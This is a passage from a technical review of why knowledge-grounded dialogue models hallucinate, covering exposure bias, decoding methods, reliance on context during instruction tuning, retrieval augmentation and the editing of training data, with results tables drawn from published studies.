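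For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratios on five measures ranged from 0.998 to 1.008 and showed little sign of growing as the prefixes got longer. When He and colleagues scrambled the words of the human prefixes instead, the ratio for BLEU was between 1.06 and 1.10, so the measure was sensitive to damaged prefixes. The model produced recognisable sentences even after a string of random words. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and conclude that people may have overestimated exposure bias.

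But a model can recover fluency without recovering factual accuracy. This task has no source, and BLEU rewards wording that resembles other Wikipedia text, whether or not it is true of the subject. Voita and colleagues' translation model also received fluent prefixes, and its use of the source still collapsed.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion by treating text generation as imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's recorded decisions. Each prefix is a situation, and the next token is the action taken in it. Teacher forcing corresponds to behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, where the learner practises only in situations that the expert reached.

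Let $\epsilon$ be the average KL divergence per token from the expert to the model after the expert's prefixes. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the total divergence over $T$ tokens after the model's own prefixes. Arora and colleagues borrow the bounds

$$T\epsilon \;\leq\; \mathcal{R} \;\leq\; T^2\epsilon$$

Errors do not accumulate at the lower bound, but at the upper bound each mistake spoils everything that follows, so a 20-token reply could contain 20 times as much error as its per-token error would imply. The upper bound is a rough guide to the worst case because it comes from a theorem that assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, and a KL divergence can exceed 1. The lower bound assumes that a model does no better after its own prefixes than after human ones.

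Arora and colleagues measured error accumulation by comparing ordinary GPT-2 with an expert, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Ordinary GPT-2 continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Total error grew faster than length, and exceeded the lower bound by 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search and 39% with plain sampling.

Even 70% above the lower bound is far from the worst case, which would be 512 times the lower bound, although the growth has been described as nearly quadratic. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length. If this also holds for short texts, a 20-token reply would have an excess of only 2% or 3%. Exposure bias could therefore matter a great deal for a long article but very little for a chat reply.

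In the same study, a model's log perplexity correlated almost perfectly with its error after human prefixes (0.9997), but only weakly with its error per token after its own prefixes (0.40). A developer therefore can't tell from perplexity on held-out human replies how a model behaves once it has made a mistake.

None of these experiments used grounded dialogue, and the 2022 audit of dialogue models only suggested exposure bias as an explanation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) still describes "cascading hallucinations" as a consequence of teacher forcing, but it is a position paper that bases this claim on earlier work, including that of Arora and colleagues.

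### How decoding can change the rate

Decoding can make a model less faithful than its corpus even if the model has learned the human distribution perfectly. Suppose 38% of people answer a question about surfing with the same supported reply, which begins "Surfers". The other 62% begin with "I" and describe one of ten invented experiences, each equally common.

| Method | Unsupported replies |
|---|---|
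| Sampling from the full distribution | 62% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6 | 100% |
| Search for the most probable whole reply | 0% |

Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling both choose "I" as the first word. A search over whole replies finds the supported one, because its probability is 0.38 and each invention's is only 0.062. The result therefore depends on whether the supported or the unsupported replies are more varied, and on where in the reply they differ.

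When the passage states a fact, the model usually ranks the supported token first, and any error then comes from the random draw in sampling. If the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always chooses it, while full sampling draws a lower-ranked token one time in ten. With three such facts in a reply, sampling gets at least one wrong about 27% of the time.

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations based on facts from a knowledge graph, and changed only the decoding method. Three annotators judged each of 300 replies per method. The table adds together the figures for intrinsic hallucinations, extrinsic hallucinations and replies with both.

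| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top 20 tokens only | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Sampling from the 20 most probable tokens almost doubled the hallucination rate compared with greedy decoding. The 19-point gap is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between greedy decoding and beam search is small enough to be due to chance.

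Dziri and colleagues conclude that more varied replies contain more hallucination, but the results for the two nucleus sampling settings don't fully support this. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removed many unlikely tokens and nearly doubled the share of generic replies, yet did not reduce hallucination.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether models generally amplify hallucination. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG mention entities supported neither by the conversation nor by nearby facts in the graph. The model hallucinated less often than that with every decoding method. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human one counts unsupported entities and the model ones come from annotators, but they don't suggest that the model did worse than people.

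Later comparisons mostly found an effect in the same direction. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, generated replies to FaithDial conversations with 37 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Greedy decoding and beam search produced less hallucination than three sampling methods on most automatic measures. BERTScore against the knowledge was one exception. They did not collect human labels for these replies, and most of the measures agreed poorly with human labels on other datasets.

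*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* reports that replies from beam search and from nucleus sampling with a low threshold overlapped about equally with the human reference, but the sampled replies overlapped less with the knowledge. *Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?* (2022) reports a similar effect in conversations about images, where sampling from the full distribution or from the top few tokens adds words unrelated to the picture.

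This ranking of the methods reverses the one Arora and colleagues found, where greedy decoding and beam search accumulated the most excess error. These methods often repeat themselves in long texts without a source, but in short replies with a passage they tend to keep the model on its best-supported guess. If accumulated error were the main cause of hallucination in short grounded replies, greedy decoding should have done worst, but it did best. More likely text is not always more faithful, however, since Wang and Sennrich found more hallucination with larger beams.

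Decoding probably contributed to the hallucination rates in the 2022 audit, which used nucleus sampling throughout. But GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated at different rates under the same setting, so the models must also have learned different probabilities.

### Recalling an answer instead of reading it

A pretrained model has often seen the contents of a passage before. If the passage says that Einstein loved playing the violin and the reference answer repeats this, the model can predict "violin" from the passage or from memory, and the loss is the same either way. If the passage says the same about someone called Emmy, the model needs the passage to predict "violin". In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues use this pair to distinguish examples where the context is redundant from those where it is critical.

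They tested what happens to a model's reliance on its context during instruction tuning. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B for up to two passes over three common collections of instructions, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. As tuning went on, they repeatedly tested the models on questions where the context contradicted something the models were likely to know:

- Biographies of 500 real people, with names, achievements and other details swapped.
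- 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events, with the answer at varying positions in the passage.
- Famous quotations with an instruction to end them differently, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Goyal and colleagues measured reliance as the share of outputs containing the answer that the context or instruction called for. This share rose and then fell in every combination of model and dataset. When they tuned Llama 2 on TULU, it rose from 40% to almost 90% on the fictional events and then gradually declined. On the quotations, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Their summary figure for the same model goes from 30% to 60% and then down to about 35%.

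The model's reliance on the context often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Average performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving after that, so a developer watching those scores would see no sign of the decline. Explicitly telling the model to prefer the context did not prevent it.

Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause, using Llama 2 and Alpaca:

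1. They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capital cities, then tested the model on passages giving false capitals. The decline remained, so the model had not simply memorised the tested facts during tuning.
2. They kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the data. The decline remained.
3. They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. The decline almost disappeared.

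They found the same pattern with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. When the model was trained on the full dataset, its reliance on context peaked early and then declined. Removing the quarter of examples that were easiest to predict without the passage stopped the decline. Those examples may be easy for other reasons too, so the filter could remove more than redundant contexts. The result is still good evidence that supplying a passage with every example isn't enough to keep a model relying on it.

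Teacher forcing can make a context redundant too. If an answer lists the leading goalscorers from a country named in the context, the first player named in the human-written answer reveals the country, and the model can predict the others without using the context. Similarly, in the surfing reply, the model hardly needs the passage to predict "wave" after the human-written prefix "the forward face of a moving".

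### The gradient argument

The early rise and later fall follow from how strongly each kind of example pushes on the weights. The push on the reference token's score has magnitude $1 - q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose that at the start $q$ is 0.05 when the context is critical and 0.8 when it is redundant. The magnitudes are then 0.95 and 0.2, so training mostly teaches the model to use the context. If the two probabilities later reach 0.98 and 0.9, the magnitudes are 0.02 and 0.1, and a redundant example has five times the influence of a critical one.

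Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. Its input is a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The scores for the next token are

$$\sigma_c\, v(c) + \sigma_s\, v(s) + \sigma_r\, v(r)$$

The $\sigma$ terms are attention weights, and $v(\cdot)$ is each input token's contribution to the scores of possible answers. For a memorised fact, $v(s)$ favours the right answer more strongly than $v(c)$ does. The model can therefore reduce its loss on that fact by moving attention from the context to the subject, even though the context contains the answer.

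Under their assumptions, which include a suitable learning rate and at least as many critical examples as redundant ones, the first gradient step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. If a test context names the wrong capital, the model becomes more likely to give that answer after the first step and less likely after the second. Two related results show how the problem can get worse. Adding pure-recall examples, which have no context, pushes attention further towards the subject, and training $v$ as well lets the model memorise new facts, which turns critical examples into redundant ones.

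The proof covers two steps in a very small model, so it shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in Llama 2. Llama 2's average attention to the context rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence.

Their attempts to prevent the decline had limited success:

- **Counterfactual examples.** They added examples with altered facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca. The model then followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding 1% to TULU made little difference to either the conflicts or SQuAD.
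- **Training only the attention weights.** Updating only the parts of the model that decide where to attend helped on the fictional events, but not on the biographies or quotations, and it could lower scores on standard tests.
- **Filtering.** Removing redundant examples also lowered standard scores, and it requires data in which the context is separate from the question.

### How far the memory explanation applies to dialogue

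These results do not show that instruction tuning makes models less faithful overall. Kulkarni and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on FaithDial and found less hallucination after tuning, according to both a trained critic and a GPT-4 judge. The findings are compatible because Llama 2 still ended higher (35%) than it started (30%), and comparing only its first and last versions would miss the peak. FaithDial passages are also rarely written to contradict what a model has learned. Some of the gain in such comparisons could come from abstention, since Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that Gemma models often declined to answer and that the critic and the judge scored these refusals well.

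In the 2025 audit of ClimateGPT's training data, the model became less faithful when trained without the closed-ended questions. This fits the idea that a model needs examples in which it must use the context. But the audit didn't test that idea directly, because it did not sort examples by how well a model could predict the answers without the context.

In dialogue, parametric knowledge most plausibly leads a model to add true or half-remembered details that the passage lacks. A model trained on text about *The Social Network* may name an actor whom the passage does not mention. Parametric knowledge can also influence which document a model follows when a system retrieves several. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which models given conflicting documents tended to follow the one that agreed with their pretraining.

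Parametric knowledge is a weaker explanation for a model's claim to have surfed for years, because that claim is neither a fact about the passage's subject nor an alternative to anything in the passage. The passage also isn't usually redundant in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, since BART-Large predicted the replies much better when given the selected sentence. Some of the selected sentences probably are redundant, but nobody has measured how many, or whether they are the ones that models later ignore.

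### Which causes experiments have isolated

Decoding is the only one of these causes that researchers have varied by itself in grounded dialogue with people judging the replies. Changing it clearly affects how often a model hallucinates, but this does not prove that decoding made GPT-2 hallucinate more than the human wizards. The filtering experiments show that redundant training examples are one cause of declining reliance on context, but only for questions where the context conflicts with the model's memory. Training a translation model with word dropout, which corrupts the prefixes, makes it use its source more. Exposure bias remains a conjectured cause of hallucination in dialogue models, and the measurements on short texts suggest that any effect is modest.

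Three more tests on a model trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* would settle much of this. Researchers could sample replies from the model's full distribution without truncation, then have the same annotators judge them alongside human replies to the same test conversations. If the model's replies still contained more unsupported content, the difference would have to come from what the model learned. To test exposure bias, researchers could have the model finish supported half-replies, some written by people and some by the model, and compare how often it adds something unsupported to each kind. To test the influence of parametric knowledge, they could change a fact in each passage and count how often the reply gives the original fact instead.

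## Supplying the knowledge: what retrieval and attention fix and what they leave

A generator that never receives the relevant passage must either abstain or answer from memory, so an obvious first remedy is to improve the search that finds the passage. Developers can also change the model's architecture so that it makes more use of what the search finds. Neither change requires a different loss, so training can still reward the model for reproducing whatever people wrote.

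### Facts as a cure for dull replies

Early neural systems that read outside text aimed to make chatbots more informative, rather than more faithful to that text. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018) compared a person's reply with that of a model trained only on conversations. Told that someone was going to a particular restaurant that night, the model replied "Have a great time!", while the person recommended a dish.

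Their system looks for the name of a business in the user's message and fetches comments that customers have left about it on Foursquare, a review site. It keeps the ten comments closest in wording to the message and combines them with the conversation:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(u^\top A r_i\right), \qquad \hat{u} = u + \sum_i p_i\, C r_i$$

Here $u$ is a vector summarising the conversation, $r_i$ records which words comment $i$ contains, and $A$ and $C$ are learned matrices. The model writes its reply from $\hat{u}$. Since $r_i$ does not encode word order, "the food is better than the service" and "the service is better than the food" give the model identical input.

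The design also treated the comments as facts, although Ghazvininejad and colleagues acknowledged that these could be subjective or inaccurate. It assumed that human replies were related to the comments, but the researchers had paired about a million Twitter exchanges with comments afterwards, by matching business names, so the people replying may never have seen the comments.

Seven judges compared each of 500 pairs of replies. The grounded model scored 0.521 for informativeness and an ordinary model 0.479, on a scale where the two scores add up to 1. The difference in appropriateness was not significant. Nobody judged whether the comments supported the replies. One reply included praise for a jeweller's bracelets "and the meaning behind them", though no comment mentioned a meaning. Ghazvininejad and colleagues describe this detail as "inferred", but it is a hallucination under the definition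 used here.

They also trained a version to reproduce the comments themselves. Its replies were more informative than the ordinary model's (0.522 against 0.478) but less appropriate (0.463 against 0.537). This was an early sign that training a model to stay closer to its sources can make it worse at conversation.

### How retrieval-augmented dialogue works

Later systems search much larger collections and learn what to look for. A typical one works in three steps:

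1. One encoder turns the conversation history $x$ into a vector. A second encoder has already turned every passage $z$ in the collection into a vector.
2. The system takes the dot product of the history's vector with the passage vectors and keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five. These scores also give each passage a probability $p(z \mid x)$.
3. The generator writes a reply from the history and the retrieved passages.

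The search query has to include enough of the conversation. In a conversation about surfing, "Where do people do it?" is useless as a query on its own. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, searching with only the last turn was much worse on every measure than searching with the whole history.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in its original form, has the generator read each passage separately and then adds up the results. The sum can cover whole replies (RAG-Sequence) or single tokens (RAG-Token):

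$$p_{\text{seq}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, z)$$

$$p_{\text{tok}}(y \mid x) = \prod_i \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, z)$$

The order of the sum and the product affects faithfulness. Suppose the retriever gives equal weight to passages about two people, one born in France in 1977 and the other in England in 1931, and the generator always copies from the passage it is given. Sampling from RAG-Sequence gives either "1977, France" or "1931, England". RAG-Token picks a year and then weights the two passages equally again for the country, so half of its replies combine one person's year with the other's country.

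Both versions also train the retriever's history encoder with cross-entropy. A passage gains weight if it makes the human reply easier to predict, which usually favours relevant passages but does not require them to support the reply.

Another method, Fusion-in-Decoder, encodes each passage separately with the history, and the generator then attends to all of them at once. It can combine facts from several passages, but it does not use the retrieval probabilities, so the loss does not train the retriever.

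Many systems simply keep the best passage. Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, derive this as an approximation to the sum over passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx p(\hat{z} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \hat{z}), \qquad \hat{z} = \arg\max_z p(z \mid x)$$

The first factor is the same for every possible reply, so it doesn't affect which reply the system chooses. A passage that barely outscored the others in the search therefore influences the reply as much as one that outscored them by a wide margin.

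### What retrieval did to error rates

The retrieval experiments tested these methods on *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations about topics absent from training. All the models in the table were built on BART-Large, and those with retrieval searched all of Wikipedia. Annotators judged 100 replies from each model. They saw the conversation, the human reply and its source, and the retrieved document that most resembled the model's reply. They marked a reply as hallucinated if any of it was incorrect, and as knowledgeable if it contained any correct information.

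| Model | Passages | Hallucinated | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Retrieval cut the hallucination rate by up to 60 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The differences among the retrieval methods are less certain. RAG-Token hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence, as the example of the two birthplaces would suggest, but only by about 1.5 standard errors. Fusion-in-Decoder hallucinated more with 25 passages than with five, by about 2.5 standard errors.

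Giving RAG-Token 25 passages instead of five lowered its perplexity and brought its replies closer to the human ones, but the annotators found somewhat more hallucination.

These rates measure factual errors rather than unsupported claims, and the annotators were researchers from the laboratory that built the models. One user names the footballer Thierry Henry as a favourite. Without retrieval, BART replied that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The Fusion-in-Decoder model replied "I love him too!", gave his correct birth year and called him the current manager of Monaco. He had since left the club, but was still its manager at the date of the Wikipedia copy the system searched. The claim about Monaco is faithful if the retrieved passage contained it. The professed love is unfaithful, but a test of factual accuracy is unlikely to penalise it.

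Retrieval also can't do much if the training replies barely use the knowledge. On CMU-DoG, the word overlap (F1) between BART's replies and the relevant document section was 6.6 without knowledge, 8.2 with retrieval and 8.6 with the correct section. Human replies scored 5.2. Any short reply scores low against such long sections, but providing the correct section still added only two points. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, providing the correct sentence more than tripled the score.

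### Errors that remain with the correct passage

To find out how much depends on retrieval, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, gave the same generators knowledge of different quality. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia* with cross-entropy and had each answer 100 test conversations, using three decoding methods. The knowledge came from one of three sources:

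- the sentence that the human wizard had selected;
- the closest sentence found by a similarity search of the articles used for the corpus;
- a passage that Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), a general-purpose retriever, found among 21 million.

Crowdworkers first rated whether each reply suited the conversation and contained anything to verify. This left 1,869 of the 3,600 replies, or about 52 for each combination of model, decoding method and knowledge source. Three workers then judged whether each remaining reply added information found in neither the conversation nor the supplied knowledge. The averages below are unweighted means of the published rates.

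| Knowledge | Range | Average | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard's sentence | 3.2–22.2% | 13.4% | 19.5% | 6.4% |
| Similarity search | 16.0–32.5% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| DPR | 18.2–43.2% | 30.4% | 37.6% | 26.8% |

All 12 pairings of model size and decoding method hallucinated less with the wizard's sentence than with DPR, but every pairing still hallucinated sometimes, even with that correct sentence. The largest model's advantage was also greatest with the correct sentence. After the similarity search, it hallucinated almost as often as the smallest model.

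A poor retrieved passage increases hallucination even though the judges compare the reply with that same passage, probably because the models were trained on sentences that wizards had chosen for their replies. The models had little practice in recognising irrelevant passages, so they recalled or invented an answer instead.

The gap may exaggerate the difference a good retriever would make, because DPR searched with only the last turn. The individual rates are also imprecise. The lowest, 3.2%, probably represents one or two replies, and the workers agreed poorly about hallucination (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21).

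These rates are far below GPT-2's in the 2022 audit, partly because Santhanam and colleagues excluded replies with nothing to verify, which were a third of the appropriate replies. They also accepted "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" as consistent with a passage listing the four tennis players. Under the audit's criteria, that preference would have counted as unsupported.

### Making the passage harder to ignore

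If a model has the right passage but doesn't use it well, a developer can change how it reads. In the networks these models use, attention determines how much each input token contributes to the next prediction. The attention weights add up to 1, so if the history and the passage form one continuous input, they compete for the same total:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{history}} a_j + \sum_{j \in \text{passage}} a_j = 1$$

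*Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (2021) introduced DoHA, which gives BART an additional attention mechanism that covers only the document. Its weights add up to 1 over the document, so a long dialogue history cannot reduce the total attention the document gets from this mechanism. The model can still add things that the document doesn't contain.

DoHA, which adds extra attention to BART, hallucinated less than GPT-2 in the 2022 audit. That comparison doesn't show how much the extra attention helped, because GPT-2 and BART differ in other ways. Comparing DoHA with plain BART would isolate the effect of the attention.

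*A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2020) removes some of the model's attention links. The model receives the conversation, a few control phrases that the reply should build on, and the source sentences containing those phrases. While it encodes this input, each phrase can attend only to the sentences that contain it, and the sentences cannot attend to one another, though the reply can still attend to everything.

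They trained and tested the model on Reddit discussions of web pages. To imitate a user typing keywords, they took the control phrases from wording that appeared in both the page and the human reply, which gave the model a hint about the reply it was supposed to write. The table shows which system the judges preferred.

| Comparison | Restricted attention preferred | Tied | Alternative preferred |
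|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, against ordinary attention with the same input | 28.1% | 44.3% | 27.6% |
| Consistency, against the same phrases without source sentences | 37.6% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Relevance, against ordinary attention with the same input | 38.1% | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Restricting attention made replies more relevant but no more consistent with the source. The consistency gain came from supplying source sentences. Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit from supplying them. In 100 examples, the probability of a name or other entity from the human reply averaged only 77% as high without the source sentences as with them.

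Ji and colleagues built RHO for knowledge graphs, where the grounding knowledge consists of triples. RHO learns a vector for every entity and relation in the graph. When the conversation mentions one of them, the model adds two vectors to the ordinary representation $w$ of each word in the mention:

$$\tilde{w} = w + w_{\text{local}} + w_{\text{global}}$$

The local vector comes from the entity or relation itself. The global vector is a weighted combination of all the triples supplied for the conversation, with more weight on the most relevant. RHO then generates several candidate replies. For each candidate, a separate model estimates the probability of tracing the supplied facts through the graph, given the conversation and that candidate. RHO keeps the candidate with the highest probability.

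In one example, a user asks what else Judy Davis has been in, and the supplied triple records that she starred in *The Ref*. RHO's reply includes that film. The reply from a competing system, GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, which repairs replies by querying the graph, includes *The Referendum* and *The Golden Compass*.

| System | Replies judged faithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 72.7% |
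| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.0% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 80.7% |
| RHO | 81.7% |

The second row is the fairer baseline, since RHO also builds on BART. Most of RHO's gain came from the graph vectors, and re-ranking added only one point. Over 18% of its replies still contained hallucinations. Ji and colleagues also found that some replies answered the user poorly because the model concentrated on the knowledge.

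### Current models with web search

Current assistants can search the web during a conversation, so they have far better access to knowledge than the systems of 2021 had. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether search keeps their claims grounded. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the assistant must cite sources for its factual claims.

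An automatic judge samples up to five claims per reply, reads the cited sources in full where it can, and checks whether each reference exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. For coding, the judge instead marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it uses a package or function that does not exist. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

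| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but it did not help in every domain. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. Most of its references were then real, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims, down from 83.9% without search. Some of these errors occurred because the models couldn't open PDF files, so they may have found the right paper but been unable to read it.

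Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the legal, research and medical conversations but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model. How the questions changed between turns may also matter. Coding conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes, which left less room for invention, while follow-ups about a legal case or a paper may have called for more obscure details. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

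The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed 92.5% of the time. The tested models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark measures support from pages that the model finds and cites, not from a passage that a developer supplies. A model can fail by searching badly, opening the wrong page or misreporting the right one. In Cho and colleagues' financial conversations, where the passage came with the question, the rates were in single digits. The subjects and scoring differ too much to attribute the whole gap to retrieval, but supplying the right document probably removes much of the difficulty.

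Fan and colleagues argue that tests with a supplied document may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate, because they also test whether the model can follow an instruction to use only that document. This is a fair objection for someone studying models in general, but a developer of a grounded system needs the model to follow that instruction, so the combined measurement is the useful one for them.

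### Telling retrieval failures from generation failures

Let $r$ be the share of turns for which the generator receives an adequate passage. If it hallucinates at rate $h_1$ on those turns and $h_0$ on the others, its overall rate is

$$H = r\,h_1 + (1-r)\,h_0$$

With $r = 0.8$, $h_1 = 0.05$ and $h_0 = 0.6$, the overall rate is 16%. Perfect retrieval would lower it to 5%. With the original retriever, teaching the model to abstain so that $h_0$ falls to 0.1 would lower the overall rate to 6%, though users would get fewer answers.

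To find out which failure lies behind an unsupported reply, a developer can work through the following checks:

1. Save the search query, the retrieved passages and the exact text that the generator received.
2. Check whether the collection contains the answer. If it doesn't, the model should have abstained, and a better retriever would not help.
3. If the collection contains the answer but the search missed it, retrieval failed. Check first whether the query left out earlier turns. The invented answer is a generation failure as well, because the model could have abstained.
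4. If the search found the answer but it is missing from the generator's input, look for shortened passages or files that the system could not open.
5. If the input contained the answer, generation failed. Generate several new replies with only the relevant passage. If they are faithful, the other passages were probably distracting the model. If not, the cause lies in what the model learned or how it decodes.
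6. If the error came late in the conversation, correct the assistant's earlier replies and generate again. If the error disappears, the model was probably repeating its own mistake.

The developer can estimate $h_1$ directly by running a whole test set with passages that a person has chosen. Replacing DPR's passages with the wizards' sentences lowered the average hallucination rate of Santhanam and colleagues' models from 30.4% to 13.4%. Better retrieval could therefore have removed a little over half of the hallucination they measured, and the rest would have needed a different remedy.

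## Repairing, filtering and labelling the training conversations

When a model has the right passage but still adds unsupported content, it may be imitating unsupported replies in its training data. A developer can have people rewrite those replies, or can remove them or label them as unsupported. All three methods keep the cross-entropy loss but change the data the model is trained on.

### Editing the replies

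Dziri and colleagues made FaithDial by editing *Wizard of Wikipedia*. It was easier to repair than CMU-DoG or TopicalChat because its passages were shorter and fewer of its replies had to be thrown out entirely. Ten workers did the editing after passing a 20-question test and a pilot round, and a linguistics student checked a sample of their work every day. They first labelled each of the wizard's replies and then followed the rule for that label:

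- In a hallucinated reply, replace the unsupported content with information from the passage.
- To a generic reply, add something from the passage.
- If a reply is faithful but uncooperative, make it respond to the user without going beyond the passage.
- If the passage cannot answer the user's question, admit this and continue the conversation with what the passage does contain.

Workers had to paraphrase the passage rather than copy segments of it, and an automatic check enforced this. The edited replies share about as many words with their passages as the originals did, but the copied stretches are much shorter.

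Some edits to the wizard's replies required changes to the user's turns. In the surfing conversation, the user originally asked next where the wizard likes to surf, which makes no sense once the wizard has said it is a bot. A worker replaced this with a question about waves outside the ocean, and the wizard's new answer draws on the passage to suggest lakes and rivers. Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's turns. Since 20.9% of the wizard's replies were already faithful, workers must have edited some of those too, perhaps to fit earlier changes.

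Abstentions are common in the edited conversations. A linguist examined 45 of them and found that 48% contained questions the passage could not answer. Half of the abstentions responded to factual questions about the topic, which a better passage might have answered. Another 30% responded to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions, where retrieval would not have helped. In one reply, the wizard has no rap artists to recommend and instead traces rap's history to the griots of West Africa.

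### What a model learned from the edited replies

Dziri and colleagues trained T5 with ordinary cross-entropy on each version of the data, then tested each model on conversations from FaithDial. Three people judged each of 200 replies per model and scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 on the qualities in the last three columns.

| Training data | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
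|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia*, then FaithDial | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.44 | 2.37 |

The drop from 55.8% to 23.2% is about seven standard errors, even though the training set was only about a third as large. Raters also preferred the FaithDial-trained model's faithful replies on every quality. Training on the original conversations first did no visible harm, so a developer with a large flawed corpus may need to repair only part of it and train on that part last.

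The benefit carried over to conversations from the other corpora. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial-trained model hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. However, the FaithDial-trained model's faithful replies were less cooperative than those of the models trained on each corpus.

The critic trained on FaithDial's labels greatly overstates the improvement. The hallucination rate it measured fell by 91% between the first two models, while the human-judged rate fell by 58%. It flagged only 4.3% of the FaithDial-trained model's replies, so even if every flag was right, it caught fewer than one in five of the hallucinations implied by the human-judged rate. A critic that partly judges replies by their style will be least reliable for models that have learned to write like the FaithDial editors.

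The model's hallucination rate was also 23.2%, about four times that of its training corpus, so imitation alone doesn't explain it. Three workers checked 500 edited replies from the corpus and found hallucination in 5.6% of them. The difference is more than five standard errors, though the two groups of raters may have applied different standards. Cross-entropy barely penalises an excess of this size, because the minimum extra loss is about 0.006 nats per token over a 20-token reply. Nucleus sampling may also have raised the model's rate.

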